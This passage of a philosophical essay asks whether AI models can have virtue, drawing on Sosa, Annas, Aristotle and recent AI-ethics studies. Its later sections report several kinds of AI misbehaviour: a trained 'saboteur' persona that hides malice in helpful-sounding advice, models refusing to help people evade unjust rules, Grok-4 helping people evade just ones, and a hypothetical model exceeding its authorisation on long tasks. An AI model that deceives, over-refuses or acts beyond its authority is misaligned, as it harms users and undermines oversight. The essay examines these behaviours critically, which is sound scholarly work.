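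The requirement of safety matters most in the case of Barney, who sees a real barn in a district where, unknown to him, most of the apparent barns are façades. Pritchard denies that Barney knows it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a façade. Sosa allows that he knows, because he did identify a real barn by sight. Whoever is right about knowledge, moral credit works as Sosa's theory predicts. Suppose a man comforts a grieving friend, unaware that he narrowly avoided a drug that would have made him savage that evening. He could easily have been cruel, but this does not diminish his kindness.

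### A rescue that fails

Riggs's distinction matters more for moral credit. A murderer's apt shot is attributable to him, which is why we blame him for it. But its aptness establishes only that he brought about the death, and we need to know more than that before we praise or blame anyone.

The woman who ran along the riverbank to get well ahead of the drowning child before jumping in could still have failed to save him. If a floating tree had knocked him under just before she reached him and he had drowned, her attempt would have been adroit but not apt in Sosa's terms, like an archer's perfectly aimed shot that a gust blows off course. Neither the archer nor the rescuer is any less skilled for having failed. But the archer wins no prize, while the rescuer deserves as much admiration as if she had saved the child.

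Suppose a man saves a child by the same method, but only because he knows that the child's father is rich and likes to reward people. His rescue is apt, he deserves credit for his swimming and judgement, and the father has good reason to be grateful. But the rescue earns him little moral credit. A person can therefore have either kind of credit without the other.

Annas argues that a virtuous act has two targets. The immediate target of rescuing a child is to get the child to safety, whereas the overall goal of all virtuous activity is to live well. She follows the Stoics in holding that achieving the overall goal depends on having the right motives, which is up to the agent, and that this is the success that matters in ethics. Knowledge, however, requires hitting the immediate target. A historian who searches the archives with perfect honesty but concludes that a forged letter is genuine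 does not know that it is genuine. Annas concludes that Zagzebski was wrong to model the intellectual virtues on the moral ones.

Stichter objects that success in a practical skill means getting the right result, such as a cured patient or a ship in the right harbour. If only a good motive counted in virtue, virtue would no longer be like a skill, and learners would have no results to learn from. He also doubts that virtue is wholly up to us. People become brave or cowardly through the dangers they happen to face, and he suggests that some Germans who helped the Nazis might have led good lives in other circumstances. He finds some support for this doubt in Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which ordinary people obeyed orders to give what they believed were painful electric shocks.

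The point about circumstances is true but does not fully answer Annas, because luck in what sort of person someone becomes is different from luck in how one of her acts turns out. We can admit that the rescuer was lucky to have had a brave mother without thinking less of her because of the tree.

The point about results applies better to a person's whole record than to a single act. A doctor can learn from a patient's death even when she did nothing wrong, but we would doubt her skill only if most of her patients died of treatable illnesses. Zagzebski's demand for reliable success also concerns the record. The rescuer meets it if she usually helps when she tries to, while someone whose rescues regularly endanger more people lacks something, however much he cares. Annas does not deny that virtuous people hit the immediate target more reliably, only that this matters most. She seems right about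 how much praise a single act deserves, and Stichter is right that a virtue which seldom achieved anything would be strange.

### What the believer wants

Sosa and Zagzebski both explain knowledge partly by intellectual virtues, but they mean different things by the term. For reliabilists such as Sosa and Greco, an intellectual virtue is an ability that reliably leads to the truth, such as good eyesight or a good memory. Zagzebski starts from traits such as open-mindedness, carefulness and perseverance, which all involve a motivation for knowledge. On her account, this motivation leads people to use methods that their community knows to be good, even when they would rather not.

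Zagzebski also requires success, but she measures it more loosely than Sosa does. She counts originality as an intellectual virtue because knowledge would not advance without it, even though most original ideas turn out to be false. A physicist who proposes ten theories and is right about one may therefore be exercising a virtue, although an archer who hit the target once in ten shots would be a poor shot.

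The importance of motive is easiest to see when two people have the same ability. Nadia and Leo check facts for a newspaper. Nadia wants the paper to print the truth, while Leo wants the bonus he gets for every mistake he finds. Each calls the hospital to check the number of people injured in a train crash, questions the person who answers, and correctly concludes that the reporter got the number wrong. Both beliefs are apt, and Leo knows the right number as well as Nadia does, though his motive is the bonus.

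Sosa requires Leo to aim at reaching the truth through competence, but does not ask why he wants the truth. In the interview, Sosa says that a quiz contestant who guesses correctly to win a prize has not really made a judgement, because a judgement aims at getting the answer right through competence and not just at getting it right. Leo meets this requirement, since a lucky guess would not stand up to his editor's questions.

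Unlike knowledge, kindness depends on motive, as the example of the nurse with the perfect contract showed. A patient has to know why the nurse comforted him to judge whether the nurse was kind. We don't need to know about the bonus to judge whether Leo knew the number.

Stichter wants to treat moral and intellectual virtues alike, both requiring motivation and the skill to hit their target. But he appeals to morality to explain why virtue demands a good motive, and that explanation does not obviously carry over to careful fact-checking. Zagzebski can reply that we do think differently of Nadia and Leo as inquirers, even though they know the same thing. If the editor stopped the bonus, Leo would stop asking and so know less than Nadia, who would probably go on ringing the hospital.

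## Good tools and good characters

As long as the newspaper pays his bonus, Leo is as good a fact-checker as Nadia, whatever he cares about. Ancient Greek used one word, *aretê*, both for excellence like his and for the goodness of a just or brave person. *Aretê* was roughly whatever makes a thing good of its kind, so a knife, a horse or an eye could have it. English translators often write "virtue", which can sound odd in those cases. If people are good in the way knives are, we might find out what virtue is by asking what people are for, as Plato and Aristotle both did. But this approach also makes it very easy to say that a machine has virtues.

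### What a horse is for

Near the end of the first book of the *Republic*, Socrates is still trying to convince Thrasymachus that just people live better than unjust ones. He asks whether a horse has an *ergon*, or function. He explains that a thing's function is what only it can do, or what it does better than anything else. Only eyes can see. People can cut a vine branch with a dagger or a chisel, but a pruning-hook made for the purpose does it better. Socrates adds that whatever has a function also has an excellence, or *aretê*, a word the Greek text on Perseus applies here to eyes and ears.

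Socrates then argues that the soul's function is to manage, deliberate and live, so a good soul does these things well and a bad one does them badly. He and Thrasymachus have already agreed that justice is the excellence of the soul. The just person therefore lives well, and since whoever lives well is happy, injustice never benefits a person more than justice does.

This conclusion depends heavily on the earlier agreement. Nothing about managing and deliberating shows that justice makes a soul good at them, and a tyrant may do both very efficiently. "Living well" is also ambiguous. We call an eye good if it sees well, but we don't think it is happy, and a person might likewise be good at living without being happy. Socrates himself says soon afterwards that he can't know whether justice is a virtue until he knows what it is.

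In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle also uses eyes and horses as examples. The excellence of an eye makes both the eye and its seeing good. The excellence of a horse makes it good at running, at carrying its rider and at "awaiting the attack of the enemy". If this is true in every case, he says, human virtue will be the state of character that makes someone a good human being who does their own work well.

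Aristotle compares human virtue with the excellence of eyes and horses. A good horse stands still while the enemy charges, but that is good for the rider and hardly for the horse. The horse is excellent at a job that somebody else gave it. Aristotle needs a human job that nobody assigned, and he thinks it is the exercise of reason. He then defines virtue as a state concerned with choice, aiming at a mean that a practically wise person would determine. By adding choice, he moves from doing one's work well to being a good person, because eyes don't choose anything and, in his view, neither do horses. A swindler also reasons well in a way. Aristotle can reply that the swindler reasons well only about how to get what he wants, and wants the wrong things. That seems right, but we can't learn from the comparison with eyes and horses which things are wrong to want.

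### A knife, a dog and two programs

A thing has functional excellence when it performs the function of its kind well, as a sharp knife does. Character virtue is a trait such as honesty, which is what earlier sections meant by "virtue." Three questions help tell them apart: who sets the end, whether the thing acts for reasons, and whether praise goes to it or to its maker.

A knife is an easy case. Its maker decided that it should cut bread, and the knife doesn't act for reasons. We thank the maker for a good knife.

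A guide dog learns to stop at kerbs and to disobey an order to cross when a car is coming. Its trainers chose this purpose, but unlike a knife, the dog also has wants of its own, such as food and company. The dog stops because of the car, but it is much harder to say whether it stops because its owner might be killed. We praise the trainers for the dog's reliability, but we also praise the dog, partly to train it and partly because it seems to deserve it. People call such dogs loyal, and this may be literally true.

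Programmers build a chess program to pursue checkmate, the aim set by the rules of the game. There is a good reason for each of its moves, since it may give up a rook now to win a queen six moves later, but the program has no reason for pursuing checkmate. Someone who admires the sacrifice is admiring the program's play, because the programmers probably could not have found the move themselves, but this admiration does not involve thinking the program generous.

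Suppose a man asks a conversational AI system how to talk to his dying aunt, who wants to know whether the family has forgiven her. The developers trained the system to give helpful and honest answers, and the man sets its task. It suggests what he might say, explains why, and changes its suggestion when he mentions that his aunt hates being humoured. So it can at least state reasons, though only evidence about how it works could show whether those reasons shaped its advice. He may thank the system for good advice, but he will complain to the company if the advice is cruel.

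### Excellent dispositions without character

Ohlhorst (2025), in *Virtues for AI*, defines virtues broadly as excellent dispositions, so anyone trying to build an excellent artificial agent is trying to build a virtuous one. Besides moral virtues, he recognises epistemic, aesthetic and practical ones, and his stock example of a practical virtue is the sharpness of a knife. He credits image generators with the aesthetic virtue of reliably producing pictures that most people like. He thought the language models of the time were good at producing plausible text but unreliable about facts. Some of his claims about their inability to reason are outdated for later systems.

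He accepts that these are more like the virtues of a knife than those of a person, since they serve limited purposes and the systems cannot develop them on their own. He discusses the use of IBM's Watson to diagnose cancer from clinical data. If such a system were given photographs of the Teletubbies, it might still return an arbitrary result because it does not detect that the pictures are outside its field, whereas a doctor would hand them back.

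This is hard to dispute because it claims so little. Ohlhorst goes further with Sosa's idea of auxiliary competences, which put someone in a position to find the truth but do not deliver it themselves. Curiosity, for example, might lead a person up a mountain from which she can see more. Ohlhorst suggests that a plugin that made ChatGPT check its answers against Wikipedia worked similarly, as a sort of habit that improved its reliability. The comparison is fair for reliability. But a curious person climbs because she wants to see, whereas the plugin resembles a newspaper's rule that everyone must ring the hospital before printing a number, which makes Leo more accurate without making him care about accuracy.

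Ohlhorst does not rule out something closer to character. He says that if you explain a rule to a responsible person, she weighs it against other considerations instead of following it slavishly, and may later work out rules of her own. He thinks a system that could do this would be a step towards the more demanding kind of virtue, and that agency may be a matter of degree.

### Doing the right thing and doing it virtuously

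Constantinescu and Crisp (2022), in *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?*, argue that present and near-future systems cannot be virtuous. They imagine a child in the path of a vehicle. A passer-by might push the child to safety on purpose, or a stone rolling down a mountain might do it by accident. They would accept that a robot that saved the child was more like the person than the stone if it worked from a general aim, such as protecting children's lives, and had to find out what that aim required here. But they distinguish doing what a virtuous person would do from doing it virtuously, which means doing it for the right reasons and from a firm disposition.

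A virtuous person also has the right feelings, and they think robots plainly have none. They set this requirement aside because defenders of moral machines may find it too human-centred, and argue that robots fail on other grounds.

The rest of Constantinescu and Crisp's argument is weaker. They grant that AI may soon meet two of Aristotle's conditions for a just act, knowledge and choosing the act for its own sake, and deny only that it has a firm character. This concedes a great deal, because the condition about choice is what most clearly separated virtue from craft. They then seem to take it back, arguing that AI lacks moral motivation and so cannot act for the right reasons. They say that the chess program AlphaZero finds strategies nobody predicted by mathematical calculation, whereas ethical deliberation considers particular people in particular contexts. But a calculation can take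 account of particular people too. In a note they explain that the inner difference they mean is one of feeling or experience, not of neurons versus circuits, so their argument about reasons depends on the feelings they had set aside.

They also argue that AI cannot acquire practical wisdom by training, because there is no fixed body of ethical truths to train it on. But a girl can learn generosity from her mother's partly mistaken example, without any such body of truths. Their better point is that practical wisdom draws on a person's own history and view of their life as a whole. The system that advises the man about his aunt has neither, and he is the one who may regret taking its advice.

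Constantinescu and Crisp leave open the possibility that AI systems might be virtuous in the distant future, perhaps if they could deliberate about their own goals and happiness as well as other people's. Such systems could also choose badly, and Constantinescu and Crisp ask whether we are ready to deal with vicious robots.

More recent writers have mostly looked for something that machines could have instead. In *Towards A Skillful-Expert Model for Virtuous Machines*, Yeung and Song (2025) draw on Aristotle, the *Zhuangzi*, the Dreyfus brothers and Annas to propose that engineers give machines counterparts of human skills rather than of human virtues. This makes sense only if skills and virtues are different, because if honesty were just a skill, a machine that had fully acquired it would be honest.

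Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, take up Constantinescu and Crisp's argument and accept that AI lacks what acting for the right reasons requires. They therefore want self-driving cars to have only a "functional" practical wisdom, the ability to make decisions that suit the situation and draw on experience. For example, drivers flash their headlights to let someone merge and put on their hazard lights to say thank you. A car could learn to do both at the right moments, which would make the roads more pleasant even though the car wouldn't be grateful to anyone. But for Aristotle practical wisdom concerns living well in general, so a version confined to driving would be closer to craft.

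*A for Artificial, but Also Alien* suggests that any virtues a hypothetical, much more capable AI had would be very strange to us, since its body, needs and sense of time would differ from ours. This fits the function argument rather well, because that argument ties a thing's excellence to its function, and a horse and an eye have different functions.

### Ends that other people gave us

One reason to deny that an AI system has a character is that its makers set its goals. On this view, a system trained to be honest is honest only in the way a knife is sharp. Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, designs artificial agents that learn from a "eudaimonic" reward, named after the Greek word for living well. Ohlhorst objects that the designer decides for the agents what counts as living well, so they are only maximising a number the designer chose.

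Children do not choose their upbringing. A girl who learns generosity from her mother does not choose her mother or the temperament that makes the lessons easy, and by the time she is old enough to object, she has already formed most of the ideas she would use to judge what she was taught. So if people could never make an end their own after getting it from someone else, nobody would have a virtue.

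Parents often bring up a child for her own good, while companies build systems for their customers, but this doesn't fully explain the difference between a good character and a good tool. The ten-year-old who became patient by looking after her small brothers was doing it for her parents' convenience, and nobody would say at fifty that her patience belonged to them. Ohlhorst also mentions a system that happens to be excellent at classifying minerals, though nobody designed it for that or ever thinks to use it that way. The lack of an intended purpose brings the system no closer to having a character.

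What someone can do with an end once she has it seems to matter more. The girl grew up and saw that her mother's generosity stopped at people of their own religion. She probably judged this by a sense of fairness she had also learned at home, not from a neutral position, but she still changed what she was aiming at. A chess program cannot ask whether winning matters, and Stenseke's agents, as Ohlhorst describes them, cannot ask whether their number measures anything worth having. A conversational system can produce an argument that being helpful is sometimes bad, but if the argument could never change what the system did, its helpfulness would still be much like a knife's sharpness.

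Praise changes similarly as a child grows up. When a three-year-old says thank you without prompting, people compliment her parents, but when she is thirty they credit her. *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, which denies that robots are the kind of agent that can deserve praise or blame, observes that children are not yet full moral agents either. But children become full moral agents, and we treat them with that in mind, often praising them for a little more than they have done so that they will grow into it. Parents also lose the power to remake their children, whereas a company can keep retraining an AI system. This alone doesn't show that the system's present dispositions are shallow, since a head injury could change a firm character too. But it does mean that the company remains responsible for those dispositions long after a parent would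 have stopped being responsible for a child's.

So we can't conclude that a system lacks virtue just because its maker set its end. But this reply does not answer Constantinescu and Crisp's point about feeling, because the girl also minded when the neighbour was hurt.

### Whether anyone should build them

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen recommended virtue as a promising framework for autonomous moral machines. Tonkens replied in *Out of character* (2012) that building machines with virtues of their own would violate the principles of virtue ethics.

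Tonkens thinks that we owe moral agents moral respect, and that it would be inconsistent to refuse a machine this respect only because it isn't human. But its developers would have decided in advance that it should, for example, fight in wars or provide sex. Giving a person such duties against her will is wrong, and giving them to a sufficiently autonomous machine may be wrong for the same reason. The developers could avoid this by making a machine that is not autonomous, but then they would no longer be building a moral agent. Tonkens also takes from Hursthouse the idea that how well a thing flourishes depends on its purpose, and presumably this applies whether the purpose comes from nature or a manufacturer. On that view a combat robot might flourish in combat, but this seems a poor defence of the decision to build it for combat.

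Parents have children without their consent, and sometimes with plans for them. A farmer may want a son to take over the farm, and most people see little wrong in this so long as the son can refuse. Tonkens considers giving the robot a say in its own purpose, but he leaves open whether this would remove the difficulty and presumes that developers don't intend to do it. If an end is one's own partly because one can reconsider it, then developers who gave a machine real honesty would also have the most reason to ask it whether it wants the purpose they chose for it.

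Tonkens allows that someone may yet find a way to build moral machines that virtue ethics could approve of. He says his worries do not necessarily apply to machines that only give people moral advice, though he thinks anyone who means to develop advisers into full agents should consider those worries early. The system that told the man how to talk to his aunt was only an adviser. If he also lets it write to the rest of the family for him and decide which of them to invite, it moves a little closer to the machines Tonkens had in mind.

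## Whether trained AI competence could count as virtue

The conversational system that advised the man about his dying aunt did it well, presumably through some ability rather than luck, since such systems give sensible advice to a great many people. We can leave open whether an artifact can have a virtue and still ask how far the system already meets the requirements philosophers have set for a good person. Between them, philosophers have required learning by practice, a wish to improve, the ability to give reasons, resistance to misuse, the right motive, a scope that covers all of life, and ease in acting well.

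### How a language model learns about ethics

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In some of that writing, people ask whether they were wrong to miss a sister's wedding, and others answer. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a July 2026 survey of his lab's work, the philosopher Seth Lazar says that models clearly pick up some moral understanding this way. He wonders why they learn good moral reasoning from text that contains so much bad moral reasoning.

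Developers then train the model further on feedback. People or other models compare two answers to the same question, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Some developers also write down the character they want the model to have. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a constitution. The principles in the 2023 version were instructions for choosing between two answers. Lazar found that early list eclectic and a bit silly, and says a much longer text, the "soul document", has replaced it and now underpins Claude's behaviour.

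Companies don't disclose their full character-training methods, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built a public version and tried it on three small models. They wrote about ten first-person sentences for each of eleven personas, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. Another model played the persona and answered a set of questions, and the small model answered the same questions without instructions. The researchers then trained the small model to favor the first set of answers over its own. Finally, they had the partly trained model write ten thousand short pieces about itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and hold two thousand conversations with itself, and they trained it on these as well.

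They then tested how easily the models lost the persona. In one test, the untrained model gave the first answer and the trained model continued the conversation. A separate program tried to recognise the persona from the continuation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95 for two of the models and 0.86 for the third. For versions trained without the writing about themselves, it scored 0.79, 0.84 and 0.66.

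### Practice, feedback and aspiration

Training resembles how Aristotle's builders learn by building. A model makes many attempts, and each correction changes it a little, whereas Ruth might wait two years to find out whether Tom was glad of her warning about the rent.

A doctor learns from whether her patients recover. In *Open Character Training*, the correction came from another model's version of how the persona would talk, and in ordinary training it comes from someone's opinion of an answer. Neither includes what happened when someone used the advice, such as whether it comforted a relative or made her cry. So the model learns to give advice that looks good to its judges, and if they like flattery, it will learn to flatter. *Open Character Training* used the same method to train a flatterer, one of its eleven personas, as it used to train the loving one.

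To fully meet this condition, a model would have to become a better adviser by learning how its advice turned out. Lazar's lab tests models on written or filmed cases, which can't show whether a model does this. Models clearly learn by practice, but they mostly practise giving answers.

The stage in which a model writes about itself looks a little like Annas's drive to aspire, because the model adds details that aren't in its constitution. One of Meta's Llama models, trained with the relaxed persona, wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". In a conversation with itself, a model whose persona put human flourishing first wrote about whether its fulfilment lay in helping people solve their own problems.

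This is elaboration, though, and the bad personas went through the same stage as the good ones. One sarcastic model's conversation with itself included a detailed account of watching paint dry. The girl who learned generosity from her mother eventually saw the limits of her mother's generosity. A model would show something like aspiration if its constitution described a kindness that extended only to some people and the model came to object without prompting. Maiya and colleagues did not test for this. Their method makes a persona firmer, and a firmer persona would presumably keep the fault.

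### Giving reasons

Lazar distinguishes analytical moral competence, the ability to recognise and understand moral reasons and so to know which actions they support, from practical moral competence, the disposition to act on those reasons. A person can have either without much of the other. Plenty of people know what they ought to do but don't do it, and Huck Finn did the right thing even though every argument he could think of was against it. Lazar admits that his lab has mostly studied analytical competence, and that people who want to behave better do not usually take a doctorate in moral philosophy.

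He claims that models already have analytical competence, at least for single cases, and evidence for this has grown quickly. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared six models from 2024 and early 2025 with members of the public. Each model and person answered five questions about a case: which features mattered morally, how much, why, what followed from them, and what further information would help. In the first experiment, 590 people compared pairs of answers to twelve published cases. They judged every model's answers at least as good as the human ones on all five questions, although the researchers had picked the best human answer to each case.

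For the second experiment, the researchers used twelve new stories, removed words such as "steal" that signal what matters, and mixed the important facts with irrelevant ones. Another 586 people compared the answers. This time three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at picking out what mattered, and the other three did about as well. The judges rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than anyone else's. This may mean that philosophers are no better at such cases, or that the judges, who were not philosophers, couldn't recognize better answers.

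Lazar now writes that models beat humans, "including philosophers", at spotting what matters in a written case. The second experiment doesn't support this. His stronger evidence is *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), which tested eight newer models on a thousand cases. It added irrelevant details or a surrounding chat to each case and checked whether the models still listed the same morally relevant features. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed much the same. A model that always picked out the wrong features would also pass, so the test measures consistency more than accuracy. Consistency about the features also doesn't guarantee a consistent verdict. Zhu and Lazar cite work in which an irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

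*MoReBench* (2025) tests how well AI models reason about moral dilemmas. For the test, 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning on a thousand dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked out of affection. A program checked which criteria each model met in the reasoning it wrote before answering. On average, the models met about 81 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 48 per cent of those on weighing considerations against one another, though the paper's text gives the lower figure as 41.5. Ability at mathematics or programming did not predict how well a model did. Models asked to reason within a particular moral theory did better with Kant's and Bentham's (about 65 per cent) than with Aristotle's (58).

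Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think these scores understate the models' ability, because the philosophers were writing lists of criteria while the models were writing free answers. When they asked the models to write lists too, those from three leading models covered between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' criteria on a sample of a hundred cases, whereas the same models' free answers had scored between 68 and 72. They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule on generality, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. Results in *MoReBench* give some support to their doubts, since experts who wrote careful answers to thirty of the cases averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1.

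It is fair to give philosophers and models the same task, but this one may be too easy. Four much smaller models, whose free answers scored only 53 to 58, produced lists that covered 81 to 86 per cent, and two of them beat one of the leading models. A test on which a tiny model does as well as a large one probably measures whether a model knows what kinds of consideration matter in a dilemma, which it could have learned from reading, rather than how well it decides between them. A nurse might be able to list everything that could matter to a frightened patient and still not know what to say to a particular one. Zhu and Lazar partly accept this point, since they say that listing considerations and organising them into a good answer are different abilities.

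A more general worry about such tests is that a model could pass them without being morally competent. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. According to UAB, one co-author's university, they have in mind uses such as deciding who gets an organ transplant, where people would need to know how and why a model reached its answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the risk a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Kilov and colleagues compare this to a program that predicted exactly how people answer sums, including their usual mistakes, which would not thereby know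 any arithmetic.

Annas's articulacy condition requires experts to justify their decisions, not to report how they reached them, so in one sense models meet it easily. The man could ask his adviser why it suggested those words and get a better explanation than most friends would give. But we took articulacy as a sign of understanding because people find it hard to give good reasons for something they don't understand. Lazar says that current models can easily produce a justification for any side of a question. If the system would have defended the opposite advice just as fluently, the man can learn little from its explanation about why it gave this advice, though it may still help him think.

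### Acting on the reasons

The evidence for practical competence is thinner and less favourable. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models help people get round rules that don't deserve obedience. In one case, a journalist under an authoritarian government wants to evade the censors. In others, the rule is absurd, or fair but unfairly applied, or the person has a good reason to make an exception. They wrote 1,290 cases with a model's help, including some in which the rule was perfectly just, and gave them to eighteen versions of models from seven families.

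The models gave usable help in 24.6 per cent of the cases where the rule was bad and 4.2 per cent of those where it was good. They responded to the difference, but in about three-quarters of the bad-rule cases they refused or offered something else, such as sympathy or the address of a legal service, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. A program that classified the answers found such discussion in 57.5 per cent of the bad-rule cases. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise a reason without acting on it.

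That may be right, though the figures overstate it. Two human reviewers credited the models with less discussion than the program did. Some of the refusals also had a separate justification, because an automatic check flagged 57.4 per cent of the bad-rule cases as calling for knowledge that could itself be dangerous. In the remaining cases, the models still failed to help 59.6 per cent of the time. And a sensible friend might sometimes tell the journalist to find a lawyer first.

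The differences between models are harder to explain away. Several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 helped with 7.7 to 10.8 per cent of the requests to evade bad rules. xAI's Grok-4 helped with 58 per cent of those, but also with a third of the requests to evade good rules. Claude and Google's Gemini were best at telling the two kinds of request apart, but no model did it well. A person may be able to explain what makes a rule unjust and still obey every rule, or hardly any.

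The study doesn't show that the models wanted to help, so it doesn't establish that their refusals were weakness of will. Lazar blames the training, which teaches models to refuse anything that looks like rule-breaking. A closer human comparison may be a clerk who sees that a regulation is silly but applies it because his office requires him to. He might do so out of prudence, cowardice or habit.

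On the other side, Lazar points out that models decide every day which requests to answer for millions of users, and mostly decide reasonably, which is a kind of conduct. But most of those decisions concern a single reply, and a system that can take many steps on its own has more opportunities to do wrong. Suppose a company's tests show that a model working alone on long tasks sometimes does things nobody authorised. The tests may not show whether the model misjudged what it was allowed to do or recognised the limits and exceeded them. On Lazar's distinction, the first would be a failure of analytical competence and the second of practical competence, and a written dilemma would probably have revealed neither.

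### Resistance to misuse

If a good disposition could serve bad ends as easily as good ones, it would be a skill and not a virtue. Evidence that a model's disposition is not equally suited to bad ends would have to show that the model still behaves well when a user or its own calculations give it a reason not to.

*Open Character Training* shows that the same method can produce good or bad character. The researchers trained a loving persona and a saboteur from the same three models, using the same steps. Trained personas were harder to dislodge than those set up by instructions alone, even when a user told the model to stop pretending. But the researchers averaged their results over all eleven personas, so the results include the saboteur's resistance to being talked out of sabotage. Aristotle required virtue to be a firm disposition, which such resistance resembles, but firmness alone doesn't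 make a disposition virtuous, since cruelty can be firm too.

The saboteur also raises the puzzle of the *Hippias Minor*. After training, the saboteur version of Llama answered 34.1 per cent of the questions correctly on a test of truthfulness, down from 45.9. The researchers suggest that the drop may be by design, since the model's constitution called for advice that sounded helpful but misled. If so, the model is like a good speller who writes the wrong letters on purpose. But the score would also fall if the training had damaged the model's knowledge, which would make it more like someone who had become worse at spelling.

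A defender of machine virtue can reasonably reply that people can corrupt a child too, and that this doesn't make a well-brought-up child's honesty a mere tool. The misuse objection concerns what someone can do with an ability she already has, whereas retraining replaces the ability. The relevant tests are therefore those in which someone tries to misuse an unchanged model. Grok-4's readiness to help people evade just rules is a failure on such a test. The other models' caution is a partial success, since it leaves users worse off when the rule is unjust.

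### Motive

How an agent acquired a disposition doesn't settle what it now cares about. An employee may check facts only to earn a bonus, but a girl whose mother praised her for sharing sweets can grow up to be generous without thinking of praise. Likewise, a model trained with reward need not act only for reward.

It is harder to say what would count as evidence of caring. One kind would be conduct that protects people in situations that training never covered and nobody is monitoring, like the nurse who stays with a patient on the night when the manager counts only charts. Another would be something inside the model that works as caring does in people, detecting someone's distress and leading the model to respond to it. Lazar asks what would follow if models' moral judgements relied on circuits that work as emotions do, and cites a 2026 paper by Sofroniew and colleagues, *Emotion Concepts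 and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

Suppose a model does have such circuits, and that they affect what it writes. On Doring's view, emotions represent the world in a certain way and also move us to act, and a circuit might do both. The model would then have something that the nurse with the perfect contract lacks, since he reads fear accurately but isn't moved by it. But this wouldn't show that the model feels anything. A novelist can use the concept of grief throughout a book about a funeral without grieving. Even a state that steers a model's behaviour as grief would steer a person's might involve no experience, and it might not be directed at the aunt for her own sake. A circuit for pity would be evidence of how a model responds to suffering, but someone who thinks that virtue needs real feeling, as Constantinescu and Crisp do, could accept that evidence without changing their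 view.

### Scope and ease

In one way models have a wider scope than any craftsman, because the same system answers questions about inheritance, weddings and pay. It is unclear whether the same values shape all its answers. Like Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren, whose honesty varied from one situation to another, a model might be considerate when advising about relatives and careless when advising about tenants.

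*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar 2026) tests whether a model's preferences are coherent. For example, a model that would rather a town got a good library than a swimming pool should also prefer a better library to the same pool. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of a hundred statements, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between every version and each of thirty fixed alternatives, twenty times per pair. For each statement and alternative, a model passed if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 per cent of the time when it answered at once and 58.6 per cent when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1 and 74.3 per cent of the time, respectively.

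The test is strict, since one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure, and Lazar grants that people are rarely coherent either. He also says that nobody should expect a model's real choices to match its stated ones. The results still matter for scope, because his lab found that models were more coherent on statements close to the subjects of their training. He suspects that training gives a model a stable character for familiar subjects, and that elsewhere it falls back on a mixture of voices from the text it first learned from. His lab hasn't yet tested this. If he is right, a model's honesty would be limited in much the same way as that of the boy who never copied in exams because he had been taught not to copy there.

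Practical wisdom also includes judging which ends matter in a whole life. A model can tell a doctor how to weigh her patient's needs against her daughter's concert, but it has no patients, family or free time of its own to weigh. It may know what practical wisdom would recommend to her even though it has never had to live with the results of such a choice.

The models in Ajayi and colleagues' study did better when they reasoned first. This counts against their having the ease of virtue only if a good person acts without deliberating, and research on expertise supports that view for familiar cases at most. Full virtue also excludes temptation, but it isn't clear what temptation would be in a model. Maiya and colleagues offer a rough substitute. A model that was kind only because of its instructions soon stopped being kind under pressure, while a model trained to be kind remained so without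 the reminder. The first is a little like Paul, who had to keep telling himself that the wallet wasn't his. But the saboteur needed no reminders either, and Annas observed that vicious people are as untroubled as virtuous ones.

### The skilful-expert model

One response to this mixed record is to stop looking for virtue in machines. Yeung and Song propose a "skillful-expert model", in which engineers copy human skills into machines, and they reject the more common plan of installing human virtues, such as honesty.

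This fits much of the evidence. AI models come closest to meeting the conditions of practice and giving reasons, which virtue shares with skills such as medicine and navigation. The conditions that remain in doubt, above all motive, are the ones that critics of the skill thesis have always said a skill does not require. Engineers who followed the skill model could work on whether a system recognizes a bad rule and helps accordingly, and set aside the question of its feelings.

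One remaining difficulty is that a skill needs a field, and the adviser's field is whatever people ask about, which is close to the whole of life. Another is that if the machine has only skill, the commitment to use it well has to come from someone else, such as the company or a regulator, much as a hospital has to make sure that an indifferent surgeon turns up. That may work well while someone is watching, but Lazar doubts that it can last. He argues that as systems act in more kinds of situations, nobody will be able to write a rule for each, and people will be able to trust a system in a new situation only if it has something that works like human character. So he disagrees with Yeung and Song partly about a factual question, whether skill without character carries over to unfamiliar cases. Results from his own lab give reason to wonder whether trained character carries over either.

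### Competence without virtue, or the beginnings of it

On one reading, models have a sort of moral competence but no virtue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and says that current models lack even competence, if we reserve that word for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. The reading depends on two premises. The first is that a motive of one's own is part of virtue and not just a usual cause of it, and the nurse with the perfect contract is a strong argument for that. The second is that models have no such motive. Nobody has shown this, and those who are confident of it usually believe that caring requires feeling and that models feel nothing. Higher scores on any of the tests would not affect either premise.

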